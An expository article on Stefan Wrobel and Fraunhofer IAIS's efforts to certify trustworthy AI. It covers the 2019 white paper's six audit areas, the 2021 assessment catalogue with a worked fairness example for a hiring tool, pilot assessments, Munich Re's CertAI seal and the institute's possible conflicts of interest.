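# Stefan Wrobel and the certification of trustworthy AI at Fraunhofer IAIS

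## Stefan Wrobel, Fraunhofer IAIS and the idea of certifying AI

Stefan Wrobel is a German computer scientist who holds a chair at the University of Bonn and directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS), an applied research institute in nearby Sankt Augustin. His field is machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software derives its behaviour from example data. Since 2019, Wrobel and the institute have argued that neutral experts should test AI applications against published criteria, and that these tests can give people good reason to trust the applications that pass. An AI application here means a machine-learned model and its surrounding software, used for a specific job in a specific setting, such as screening eye scans in a clinic.

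The 2019 white paper *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Cremers, Englander and colleagues, makes the case for certifying AI. Wrobel was one of its thirteen authors, most of whom came from computer science and the others from philosophy and law. They write that AI applications often use so much data and such complex models that users can hardly check whether a product has the features its supplier promises. A certification system based on "professional and neutral checks", they argue, could create trust and acceptance among companies and users. In the foreword, Wrobel, the philosopher Markus Gabriel and the legal scholar Frauke Rostalski announce a catalogue that "neutral inspectors" will be able to use to check applications.

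Wrobel (2022) also made the case alone in *Assessing AI Trustworthiness*, a talk that gave companies business reasons to care: reliable AI earns money, AI that meets social expectations protects the brand, and the law would soon require proof. He cited a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 1,005 managers named the obstacles to using AI. Between 67 and 78 percent of them named each of the top three obstacles, which included lack of trust. The survey supports the premise that distrust holds AI back, but it does not show whether a certificate would remove that distrust.

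### From data mining to an institute

Wrobel studied computer science in Bonn and at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, where he took a master's degree, and completed his doctorate at the University of Dortmund. He held posts in Berlin and Sankt Augustin before becoming a professor in Magdeburg. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Ausgezeichnet* (2022), he accepted an appointment in Bonn and Sankt Augustin in 2002, which the University of Bonn's *Stefan Wrobel* page describes as a joint position at the university and the institute. Fraunhofer IAIS took its present form in July 2006, when two older institutes merged. ShadowWiki's *Stefan Wrobel* dates his directorship to 2007, but it is a copy of the German Wikipedia article and so a weak source. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Stefan Wrobel* profile, he has also been a director of the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information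 Technology, a teaching and research centre that Fraunhofer runs with three universities, since 2014.

Wrobel's early research was in machine learning and data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records. A phone company might use data mining to discover that customers of a certain age on a certain tariff cancel unusually often, even though no one had suspected that group. The German Informatics Society, the country's professional association of computer scientists, made Wrobel a fellow in September 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the jury cited his early start in machine learning and the industrial applications that grew out of his theoretical work.

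The later work concerns hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with human expertise and with knowledge written in a form computers can use. For example, a model that predicts when a pump will fail could learn from sensor readings and also use physical laws of wear supplied by engineers. When he joined the state academy of sciences in May 2024, Wrobel explained the appeal by comparing it with how people learn, from courses and textbooks as well as from experience. Researchers now have to find out whether structured teaching helps machines too, he said in the Lamarr Institute's *North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences, Humanities and the Arts Welcomes Prof. Dr* (2024). Researchers in the institute's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* area, described below, also expect that building expert knowledge or simulation results into a learning system will make the system easier to verify.

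### A research institute that lives partly from contracts

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft is a German nonprofit organisation for applied research, founded in 1949. It has 74 institutes and research units, more than 30,000 employees and an annual budget of 3.6 billion euros, including 3.2 billion for contract research. Federal and state governments cover at most a third of the contract research budget with basic funding. The institutes compete for the rest, which comes from companies and publicly funded projects. Fraunhofer reports 966 million euros in income from industry for 2025, or about 30 percent of the contract research budget.

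Fraunhofer IAIS had around 350 employees in Sankt Augustin, Dresden and Heilbronn in July 2026. Its clients include banks, hospitals, manufacturers, media companies and public authorities, and *Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems IAIS* (2026) lists AI assessment among its services, alongside generative AI and process automation. Wrobel remains director. According to the institute's *Organization* page, Dirk Hecker is deputy director, and Maximilian Poretschkin, a project leader of the 2019 white paper, heads a department for AI assurance and assessments.

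The institute therefore both builds AI systems and assesses them. In the 2022 talk Wrobel described four lines of work: developing AI systems, making them safer, assessing them, and helping to write standards. One example was CertAI, an assessment service of the reinsurer Munich Re. Fraunhofer IAIS supplied the method, based on its own 2021 assessment catalogue, and helped with the technical examinations. With a sister institute, it also led the project behind Teuken-7B, an openly available language model trained in all 24 official languages of the European Union. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual und Open Source* (2024) announced the model in November 2024.

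This breadth is an advantage, since people who build models know how they fail. It also gives the institute a financial interest in demand for AI testing, so its staff's general case for certification has to be judged on its arguments. They can still be neutral towards a particular product if they neither built it nor advised its maker.

### KI.NRW, ML2R and the Lamarr Institute

Much of the certification work has run through KI.NRW, the AI platform of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which advises companies and connects them with researchers. Fraunhofer IAIS (2018) announced on 9 August 2018 that it would coordinate the new network, and the state cabinet set up the platform at the end of that year, according to the science news service idw. Half a year after the platform started, Wrobel and the state's economics minister, Andreas Pinkwart, said at a press conference that the state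 aimed to be among Europe's ten strongest AI locations within two years (KI.NRW, *NRW will in zwei Jahren zu den Top Ten Europas*).

The certification project, Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI"), was one of the platform's flagship projects and served industrial policy as well as safety. In a welcome note to the 2019 white paper, Pinkwart presented it as a way to establish "AI made in Germany" as a mark of quality. The work has continued, and the headline of Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW*, a release of 7 December 2026, credits the project with laying the foundation for AI test laboratories.

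Wrobel is connected to KI.NRW through the institute, which was still managing the platform in July 2026. In August 2026, the website menu on KI.NRW's *AI.Lab Webinar* (2026) page listed Christian Temath and Monika Löber as managing directors.

Wrobel himself headed the Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr (ML2R) with Katharina Morik of Dortmund, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr ML2R*. The federal research ministry initiated and funded the centre. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Spreading Machine Learning* announced its launch on 8 October 2018. The four partners were the Technical University of Dortmund, the University of Bonn, Fraunhofer IAIS, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Material Flow and Logistics in Dortmund.

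After an international panel evaluated ML2R, a fixed-term project, the same four partners turned it into the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which receives permanent funding from the federal government and the state. The change was recent when Fraunhofer IAIS described Wrobel as a co-director in September 2022. Transport Journal reported from the inauguration that the first leaders were Morik, Wrobel, Christian Bauckhage and Michael ten Hompel. Two of the four have since left the board, but Wrobel was still a director in September 2026, representing the University of Bonn, according to Winter (2026), in *Alice Kirchheim Appointed to the Board of Directors of the Lamarr Institute*.

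One of the Lamarr Institute's research areas is trustworthy AI. Its long-term aim is a largely automated certification process that chooses tests according to the recorded characteristics of the learning method. Its researchers also work on models whose results people can interpret, and on robustness tests in which they disturb a model's inputs, sometimes to fool it. The area's contact is Jakob Rehof, who represents Dortmund on the institute's board. The institute says that turning mathematical proofs about learning methods into usable test procedures is still a task for future research.

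### What it means to test and certify a product

The vocabulary of certification comes from ordinary products, such as bicycle helmets. A *test* is a procedure with a recordable result. For example, a technician puts a helmet on a dummy head, drops them onto a steel block and measures the shock. A *standard* is a published document that specifies how to run the test and which result counts as a pass. Without one, two laboratories could drop the same helmet from different heights and disagree about whether it passes.

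*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets a published set of requirements, so the buyer doesn't have to test it. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets legal requirements. The manufacturer may do this alone for some products, while others require an outside body to take part. For AI, the term refers to how the provider of a high-risk system shows that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. A company can therefore seek a certificate that no law requires, and it can sometimes complete a conformity assessment without an outside body certifying the product.

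*Assessment* on its own is the broadest of these words. It covers any structured examination of an AI application against stated criteria, whether by the developer or an outsider.

### Why learned software resists ordinary tests

A helmet test works because helmets of the same model behave much alike and engineers know which kinds of blow matter. Programmed software can be tested in a similar way. If an online shop calculates delivery charges with separate routines for weight, distance and discounts, a tester can give each routine inputs with known right answers, then check that the routines work together.

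A machine-learned model has no such parts. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the training data, a large set of examples. In a deep neural network, the type behind most current AI, this produces many connections between simple computing units, each with a numerical weight. Cremers and colleagues wrote in 2019 of up to millions of such adjustable numbers, and Teuken-7B has seven billion. A tester cannot pick out a group of them as "the rule for stop signs" and examine that rule alone. In general, nobody can write down a formula for the inputs on which the model is reliable, either. The white paper gives the example of a traffic sign recognition system that was completely confused by inconspicuous stickers on the signs.

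Testers therefore estimate a model's error rate statistically, by running it on data not used in training and counting the errors. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size. If a model makes no errors on n randomly drawn cases, its true error rate may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A model that makes no errors on 3,000 cases could still make one in every thousand, which may be acceptable for recommending films but not for controlling brakes.

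The model's answers are also probabilistic. They are approximate, with varying uncertainty, and some questions have no definite right answer. A well-designed application can show a person the best few alternatives with a measure of confidence and let them decide. Where no person is involved, the surrounding software has to catch the doubtful cases, so an assessor has to examine that software too.

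The model's behavior also depends on its training data. If the data do not represent the conditions of use, the results are biased, so Cremers and colleagues call for regular checks during operation to see whether the two still match. They mention an image recognition system that identified horses by a watermark on the pictures rather than by the animal's shape. Ordinary statistical testing could easily miss such a fault, because test pictures from the same collection would carry the same watermark. To find it, testers need methods that show which parts of an input determined the result.

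Some applications go on learning after release, so the version in use soon differs from the one that passed the test. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racist phrases from its users within a day, and the company shut it down. The white paper described the controlled use of such applications as an unsolved problem and constant human monitoring as the best safeguard available.

Even a sound test of a model's accuracy can miss problems that arise when the model is used. In the 2022 talk Wrobel described a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the retina. In the laboratory it was more than 90 percent accurate, on a par with human experts. Researchers then followed it for eight months in eleven clinics in Thailand. The system rejected over 20 percent of the scans because the image quality was too poor, staff had to spend time retaking pictures and looking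 after the patients, and processing over the internet caused long delays.

An assessment of an AI application must first define what belongs to the application. Cremers and colleagues distinguish the AI component (the learned model and its immediate processing steps) from the software modules around it, and both from the larger system in which the application works. The same pedestrian recognition can go into a car, a drone or a property surveillance system. A car that misses a pedestrian may kill them, while a surveillance system that recognises people perfectly can still violate their privacy, so an inspector would have to ask different questions about each.

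## What an AI certificate should attest: the 2019 white paper

Even when inspectors ask different questions about a car and a surveillance system, they need a common framework to make their results comparable. In the 2019 white paper, Cremers and colleagues proposed one with six "audit areas". Nine of the thirteen authors, including Wrobel, worked at Fraunhofer IAIS, three at the University of Bonn and one at the University of Cologne. Unlike the foreword, the chapters carry no individual names, so their arguments belong to the whole team.

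The certificate is meant to confirm that an application is technically reliable and that its use is ethically and legally responsible. Accredited inspectors would check applications using a catalogue that the team was drafting with the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity authority.

### From European guidelines to checkable requirements

The team started from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the Commission, presented on 8 April. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group added questions for checking each requirement, and in July 2020 these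 became a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI.

Cremers and colleagues adopted the recommendations but found them too general to certify against. They write that the expert group had not dealt with national law or turned its ethical demands into requirements an inspector could apply. The team therefore derived its areas from existing principles, such as the legal principle of equal treatment, and divided them so that a different specialist could examine each. Wrobel said in his 2022 talk that Fraunhofer IAIS, which worked on the white paper, had also collaborated on the European guidelines.

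Most of the seven requirements reappear in the white paper, which splits robustness and safety into two areas but has no separate area for well-being or accountability. The team counts the environment and constitutional democracy among the interests certification should protect, and it places a general question about social values and laws above the six areas. But none of the six would lead an inspector to ask how much electricity an application uses.

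### The six audit areas

*Fairness* concerns whether the AI treats everyone affected fairly. One of the white paper's examples is Google Photos, which labelled people with dark skin as gorillas. Models pick up such faults from data that reflect old prejudices or contain too few examples of some groups. To make fairness measurable, the developers must first name the groups that need protection, then choose a definition. Group fairness requires comparable results across groups, while individual fairness requires the same treatment for the same kind of person. The two can conflict. Suppose 60 percent of one group of loan applicants and 40 percent of another score above a bank's cut-off. The bank could equalise the approval rates by lowering the cut-off for the second group, but then two people with the same score could get different answers. The white paper leaves the definition to be chosen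 for each application.

*Autonomy and control* concerns people's freedom to make their own decisions. The team argues that a self-driving car is "autonomous" only in a loose sense, because it chooses how to reach a goal that a person has set. Virtual assistants are a harder case, since users may trust them too much or become emotionally attached to them. Users must therefore be able to intervene, withdraw their consent in stages or completely, and switch the application off. In 2022 Wrobel asked whether the degree of autonomy is appropriate, a question that can also cover how much the machine does unsupervised.

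*Transparency* concerns whether people can understand what the AI does and how it reaches its decisions. A user needs to know enough to accept or refuse a result, and highlighting the decisive passages of a text may be enough for that. An expert must be able to trace the application's general behaviour from logs and documentation, but need not be able to predict every output. The difficult cases are black boxes, models whose inner workings nobody can follow. One remedy in the white paper is LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those responses. The simple model gives only an approximate explanation of a single result.

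*Reliability* covers correct outputs, sound estimates of uncertainty, and robustness to harmful or unexpected inputs. AI makes mistakes that no human would make, so the people working with it have never practised dealing with them. An inspector needs target values for each of these qualities, and setting them requires knowledge of the field as well as mathematics. Cremers and colleagues concede that the qualities can never be completely translated into numbers.

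*Security* covers whether the AI is protected against attacks, accidents and errors, so it includes safety in the everyday sense. The team counts a model's ability to handle a deliberately manipulated image from a car's camera as reliability. If the model fails, the surrounding software has to bring the car to a safe stop, which the team counts as security. Existing security standards are specific enough to test against but were not written for AI, so the team wanted to keep their essential requirements and add new ones.

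*Data protection* concerns private and other sensitive information. One example in the white paper is typing rhythm, which can identify a person with about 95 percent reliability. Someone with a database linking typing patterns to names could therefore identify who typed an apparently anonymous sample. The area also covers business secrets that involve no personal data, such as machine records that show how busy a factory is. The certificate would supply a documented analysis of the risks, but the company's data protection officer would still make the final decision.

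### When the areas conflict

A model that people can read, such as a set of if-then rules, is often less accurate and less robust than a black box. Cremers and colleagues call this a long-known dilemma. Explanation methods ease it by letting the developer keep the more accurate model, but an expert who uses them still sees less of how the model works than someone reading the rules directly.

Transparency also conflicts with trade secrets, since disclosing how a model works may help a supplier's competitors. Under the white paper, applications that affect other people's rights must generally be transparent, though in exceptional cases they may remain opaque if this is proportionate. Suppliers do not have to open other applications to outsiders unless society's interest in understanding them outweighs the supplier's interest in secrecy.

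German courts use the principle of proportionality to judge measures that restrict a right. They ask whether the measure serves a legitimate aim and helps to achieve it, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden on the person affected. The white paper mentions software that US courts use when they decide on probation, to forecast the risk an offender poses. A supplier that kept such a system's workings secret would have the legitimate aim of protecting its investment, but it could take the milder step of showing the model to an independent expert bound to confidentiality. The defendant, whose freedom is at stake, also has a much stronger claim to an explanation than someone who dislikes a film recommendation. Complete secrecy would therefore probably be disproportionate for the probation software but acceptable for a film recommender.

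Independent inspection can reduce this conflict, because the inspector can examine a secret model and publish only the result. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly cite trade secrets to justify limiting outside access. Companies may also be tempted to overstate how well their systems perform.

The team says that inspectors have to weigh the six areas case by case. Proportionality does not rank the areas for them, so two competent inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same product. Their certificates would be comparable only if the catalogue also set thresholds for each kind of use.

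### The argument for certification

The white paper argues for certification on the grounds that AI will bring lasting growth only if people trust it. According to the paper, users cannot check for themselves whether a product has the properties its supplier promises, but neutral inspectors can. Their certificates would let buyers compare products, which would reward good suppliers.

Cremers and colleagues cite a McKinsey forecast that AI could add about 13 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030. They illustrate the need for trust with facial recognition, which made too many errors in a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. They point out that its legality would remain in question even if it worked perfectly. This example is a good reason to examine more than accuracy, but it is not evidence that distrust slows growth.

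The survey in Wrobel's 2022 talk comes closer to such evidence. Lack of trust in AI applications and analyses, at 67 percent, ranked behind insufficient AI expertise (78 percent) and the limited supply of AI solutions (77 percent). The slide's title presents lack of trust as an obstacle to using AI in general, but BCG's *AI Is Critical in Fight Against Climate Change* (2022) shows that the managers were answering about AI in their climate work. The slide names the climate survey as its source in small print. Even if every application had a certificate, many of these organisations would still lack skilled staff and suitable products.

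The claim that users cannot check products themselves has better support. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) says that users often cannot verify the quality of an AI system before or after they use it, and that systems that seem highly accurate can have hidden defects. A large company may be able to test a product before buying it, but a patient or a job applicant usually has no such chance.

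Inspectors may not be able to do better. Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, supports certification but says that even experts often cannot understand how AI systems reach their decisions. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Jörn Müller-Quade*, he argues that this makes certification much harder and that a single check is not enough for a system that keeps learning. He would certify only critical systems, such as those in medicine or self-driving cars, because the process is slow and complex.

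Wrobel presented the Thai eye-screening trial as a lesson about the difference between laboratory and use. The system rejected over 20 percent of the scans, so if 100 patients had one scan each, fewer than 80 would get a result at the first attempt. At the laboratory accuracy of 90 percent, about 72 would get a correct one. A certificate based only on the laboratory test would have been accurate but would still have misled the clinics. The trial supports the white paper's requirement that inspectors examine an application in its setting, but it also shows how burdensome that can be, since the problems came to light in real clinics.

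Inspectors must also be neutral. In February 2025, Fraunhofer IAIS opened an assessment department, headed by Poretschkin, that offers tests and also advises companies on complying with the EU AI Act. The department works closely with the institute's five other departments, which build AI applications, according to the press release *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025). In the same release, Wrobel said the department could respond better to companies' wishes for quality assurance that is technically sound, legally secure and economical. Those wishes are reasonable, but they come from the firms whose products need testing. A certification system would need rules that keep advising and inspecting separate for any one product.

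The last claim, about rewarding good suppliers, rests on a familiar market problem. If buyers cannot tell a careful product from a careless one, they will not pay more for the careful one, and its maker cannot recover the cost of the extra work. A certificate helps only if buyers notice and believe it. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

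Other experiments have had different results, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. In one result it reports, labels raised trust only when a system's trustworthiness was below a certain level. If that holds generally, a lax label would do the most harm, because it would raise trust in the products that deserve it least. Companies that buy AI may respond differently, since they can read the full assessment and not just the seal.

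### When a certificate tells consumers little

Poretschkin and eleven co-authors see a further risk in voluntary certificates, which they argue soon lose their meaning and confuse consumers if the requirements are unclear. Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher*innen?*, point to sustainability labels on large German shopping sites. Only 14 percent of the products labelled as sustainable had a credible seal checked by a third party, while two thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had defined and awarded itself. Digital products have a similar problem. In *Trust in data processing*, WIK counted 49 seals and certificates in Germany that might be relevant to small and medium-sized firms. These firms often have to do their own research to tell whether a seal meets their needs.

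Baeva and colleagues do not conclude that voluntary certificates are useless, but they call for minimum standards for each setting, independent testing organisations, and published information about the criteria, test methods and organisations involved. This information would come in a simple version for lay people and a detailed one for experts. They also want checks on how a company develops its system, because some qualities, such as respect for fundamental rights, are hard to measure in the finished product. Their answer is sound, but it makes the value of certification depend on institutions that were still being built. The white paper's six areas provide headings for the criteria but do not set the minimum standards.

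### "Made in Germany" and "Made in Europe"

The certificate's supporters promoted it with different slogans. Pinkwart used "AI made in Germany" in his welcome to the white paper. He had already used the phrase in Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), which does not quote Wrobel.

The foreword Wrobel signed uses a European version of the slogan, AI "Made in Europe". The German edition, *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* by Cremers, Englander and colleagues, has the same phrase in English. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Building trust in artificial intelligence*, Wrobel said in his own name that certification should help to set quality standards for "AI made in Europe". The German slogan does not appear in his quoted remarks there or on the slides of his 2022 talk.

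Others continued to use the German version. The standards organisation DIN put it at the top of its flyer for the second edition of the *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*, and the federal digital minister, Volker Wissing, used it when he announced plans for a voluntary AI seal, as Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) reported. Both slogans describe where a product comes from, but a certificate records how it performed against a set of criteria, so a neutral inspector would have to pass an American application that met them.

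### What the certificate leaves out

The white paper deals only with AI applications built for set tasks. Cremers and colleagues exclude three questions that, they write, do not concern the certification of specific applications: whether anyone should try to build AI with general intelligence, what people might owe to intelligent machines, and when an application could count as a moral agent. They do expect developers to settle at the design stage whether an application is ethically and legally permissible, and to analyse how people might misuse it.

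This approach suits a system that screens eye scans better than a large language model, which has many uses. Baeva and colleagues say that nobody can certify such a model meaningfully without considering where it will be used. A company that builds a customer service chatbot on one could apply for a certificate for the chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model would have no specific application to submit. If the model had a dangerous ability, inspectors would encounter it one application at a time, and only where it mattered for that use. They could also miss risks that, the same group notes, emerge only once a technology is widespread.

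## How the 2021 catalogue assesses an AI application

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gave inspectors a procedure for working through the six headings of the 2019 white paper, which had not included one. Fraunhofer IAIS published this assessment catalogue in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. Wrobel is the last of its ten authors, nine of whom worked at the institute. They wrote it for developers who want to build a trustworthy application and for assessors who have to examine one.

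The method has two phases. In the first, the user of the catalogue works down from the six dimensions of trustworthiness to specific risks, and then to criteria the application must meet. In the second, the user works up from measures and test results to a verdict on the whole application. This second phase produces a written case called the safeguarding argument.

### Defining the application

Before any testing, the assessor must define which software the assessment covers. The catalogue keeps the white paper's distinction between the AI component, which contains the model, and the surrounding software, now called the *embedding*. The embedding is part of the application. It feeds data to the component, displays its results and catches its failures. In a self-driving car, the application includes the software that checks the pedestrian detector's outputs for consistency, but not the software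 that plans the route.

When an outside body carries out the assessment, it starts from a short AI profile. The profile describes the problem the application solves, its inputs and outputs, how much people supervise it, whether it keeps learning while in use, and the settings in which it should not be used.

### From protection requirements to criteria

The assessor rates the *protection requirement* of each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause. For fairness, the requirement is high for a system that decides on visas, loans or medical treatment. It is medium for speech recognition, which processes what a particular person says but has little effect on that person's rights. It is low for software that predicts machine failures.

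An assessor can skip a dimension with a low rating, so rating one too low can leave a whole class of risks unexamined. Poretschkin and colleagues give personalised advertising as an example of a low rating for fairness, but a system that showed job advertisements mainly to men would affect who applied.

Reliability can never be rated low, because a low rating would mean that hardly anything was at stake if the application failed, not even earnings or reputation. In that case, the team argues, a program with random outputs would do just as well and an assessment would be pointless. The other dimensions also require an application that works to some minimum standard. Nobody would want to certify a hiring tool that chose applicants at random, even though it would accept every group at about the same rate.

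For each dimension with a medium or high rating, the assessor goes through its risk areas, which are groups of related risks that similar measures can reduce. There are 19 in all.

| Dimension | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness; control of dynamics |
| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between people and the application; information and empowerment of users and affected people |
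| Transparency | Transparency for users and affected people; transparency for experts; auditability; control of dynamics |
| Reliability | Reliability in standard cases; robustness; intercepting errors at model level; uncertainty estimation; control of dynamics |
| Safety and security | Functional safety; integrity and availability; control of dynamics |
| Data protection | Personal data; business-relevant information; control of dynamics |

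Robustness means, for example, that the model should still read a blurred or manipulated image correctly. Intercepting errors means that the software should detect and reject inputs the model was never meant to handle, such as a photograph of a cat in an eye-screening system. Control of dynamics covers changes after release. *Concept drift* occurs when outside conditions change, such as when a new law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums. *Model drift* occurs when continued learning makes the model worse.

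Within each risk area, the assessor works out which risks matter for this application and sets an objective for how much risk may remain. A wrong word from handwriting software that completes notes is a nuisance, while an error in software that checks signatures on contracts could be costly. The objective must then be translated into criteria, with numbers where possible. For each number, the developer has to justify the metric and its *target interval*, the range of acceptable values.

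### Why the catalogue sets no universal thresholds

The catalogue contains no target intervals of its own because Poretschkin and colleagues wanted it to fit every kind of machine-learning application. A minimum that suits one application would be too low for another and too high for a third.

They illustrate this with an example from the German standardisation roadmap for AI. The BLEU score rates translation software by comparing its output with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

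Even if the system scored 45, an assessor would need further criteria for errors that could harm a patient. BLEU counts matching words and phrases, so a letter that loses the "not" from "do not take with alcohol" may still score well.

### From measures to a verdict

In the second phase, the developer first documents the measures that reduce the risks or test whether they are under control, grouped under data, AI component, embedding and operation. The evidence may be a written explanation, a test report, a process description, or a combination of these. No application needs every measure in the catalogue, and developers may add others, as long as the measures together reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

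An assessor can judge whether the developer's documents are plausible, complete and appropriate, but independent tests give more assurance. An application can pass before anyone uses it, because at that stage the assessor mainly considers whether the planned monitoring would be adequate. If the application is already in use, the assessor should also check that its operators follow the plan.

The assessor then compares the results for each risk area with the criteria and records any shortfall, which does not automatically mean failure. Next, the assessor classes the remaining risks in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

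A single unacceptable risk in a dimension rated medium or high rules out a positive verdict. If every remaining risk is negligible, the application counts as trustworthy. If some risks are non-negligible, the application can pass only if they are plausibly hard to avoid because of a conflict between dimensions. For example, a bank might accept a less accurate credit model because experts can interpret it, trading some reliability for transparency. Under this rule, the bank could not justify the lower accuracy merely by citing the cost of improving it.

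### A hiring tool under the fairness criteria

Assessment under the fairness chapter depends heavily on choices that the developer makes and the assessor accepts. In a hypothetical example that is not from the catalogue, a company uses a tool to select job applicants for interview. The tool accepts 60 of 200 applicants from group A (30 percent) and 42 of 200 from group B (21 percent), so group B's acceptance rate is 0.7 times group A's.

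The tool affects people's access to work, so an assessor would probably rate the protection requirement high. The developer must then name the groups that the tool might disadvantage, starting from the grounds in German equal treatment law, such as ethnic origin, gender, disability and age. If groups A and B are younger and older applicants, but the developer compares only men and women, the gap between them will not appear in the documents.

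The developer also has to choose a definition of fairness, and the catalogue lists 19. Under *statistical parity*, the two groups should have the same acceptance rate, and the tool does badly. Under *equal opportunity*, qualified applicants should have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. Suppose 100 people in group A and 70 in group B are qualified, and the tool accepts 50 and 35 of them. Qualified applicants then have a 50 percent chance in either group, so the tool passes. It also passes under *predictive parity*, which compares the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. That share is 50 out of 60 in group A and 35 out of 42 in group B, or 83 percent in both.

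Whether equal opportunity is a suitable definition depends on where the figures of 100 and 70 come from. If the company relied on the judgement of past recruiters who undervalued group B, the tool would pass by repeating their bias.

A developer who settles on statistical parity still has to choose a metric and a target interval. The acceptance rates differ by 9 percentage points, so the tool passes if the limit is 10 points but fails if the developer instead requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

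The fairness criteria do not prescribe a sample size, which affects how precisely an assessor can estimate the gap. With 200 applicants in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 0.5 to 17.5 percentage points. An assessor who looks only at the measured gap would pass the tool under the 10-point limit, while a stricter one would ask for more data.

If the tool fails, the developer can change the training data, how the model learns, or how its outputs are processed. To reach a 30 percent acceptance rate in group B, the tool would have to accept 18 more people. If nine of them were qualified, the qualified share of those accepted from group B would fall from 83 to 73 percent. The developer could then argue that the original gap was necessary to keep the tool reliable, and the assessor would have to decide whether that was plausible.

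People make all these decisions, but the method requires the developer to record each one and the reasons for it. An outsider who reads the documents can see that the tool passed because of a 10-point limit, and can dispute that limit.

### From the 2019 plan to pilots and a private seal

In 2019 the team planned to publish the catalogue in early 2020 and then start certifying applications, but the catalogue appeared about a year and a half late. In its foreword, Pinkwart wrote that the institute had already used it in pilot assessments with companies, but described certification by independent bodies as a future step.

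The state's economics ministry supported the catalogue's development, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* page. The work continued in Zertifizierte KI, which Fraunhofer IAIS leads. The project's partners include the Federal Office for Information Security, DIN and other research institutions. It was still active in February 2026, when *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) named the lawyer Fabian Malms as its leader.

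The project's results include a set of testing tools and a common platform for running them, which Fraunhofer IAIS described in 2023 in *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*. One of the tools, ScrutinAI, lets an assessor pick out subgroups of images and look for those on which a model does badly. Wrobel demonstrated it on CT scans of heads in his 2022 talk.

Wrobel also described a pilot for a large media company that was developing software to write football reports from live match data. The assessors concentrated on reliability, transparency, and autonomy and control. They examined a demonstrator rather than a finished product, identified its risks and weaknesses, and recommended improvements. Wrobel reported no pass or fail verdict, so the pilot shows that the catalogue can help developers but does not show how it would work as the basis for a certificate.

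Munich Re's CertAI service comes closer to certification. Its assessors examine finished systems, including ones already in use, and look at both the product and the process behind it. The customer receives a quality seal and a detailed report. Munich Re was still building the business when Wrobel spoke in December 2022.

According to Poretschkin in a Fraunhofer IAIS press release, the institute had examined many applications from different companies and industries by February 2025. The institute, which published the catalogue, also called it a kind of gold standard in Germany, but did not report how many applications failed or improved. A series of assessments and a private seal followed the 2019 plan, rather than the system of accredited inspectors that the white paper had proposed.

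### Discretion, interacting components and the institute's three roles

Two assessors could both follow the rules and still reach opposite verdicts on the hiring tool. Poretschkin and colleagues accept this latitude because they want to cover many kinds of application. They point out that established IT security methods also begin with the risks of the particular product.

That is a good defence of a single assessment, but it does not help a buyer compare two products, because one may have passed under a 10-point limit and the other under a ratio of 0.8. The testing platform from Zertifizierte KI is a partial remedy, since it is meant to make tests repeatable and their results comparable. Somebody would still have to set the limits for each kind of use.

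The catalogue also doesn't cover how AI components interact. Suppose one model in a hiring tool extracts qualifications from CVs and another ranks the applicants. The first might sometimes miss foreign degrees, and the second might rank people fairly whenever its information is complete. Each could pass on its own, even though together they disadvantage applicants with foreign degrees. Assessors can use the catalogue to examine each model separately, and a test of the whole tool might reveal the problem, but the catalogue gives them no method for tracing how one model's errors affect the other.

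Another difficulty is that the institute writes the criteria, advises companies and carries out assessments. The web page that offers the catalogue also invites companies to book a consultation. An institute in this position could, even unintentionally, write criteria that suit the services it sells.

Several safeguards make it harder to bend the criteria unnoticed. The catalogue is free and public, so critics can inspect the criteria and competitors can use them. The cybersecurity authority and DIN take part in Zertifizierte KI, and Munich Re offers the CertAI seal. Advice and inspection still need to be kept separate.

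### Foundation models, daily development and agents

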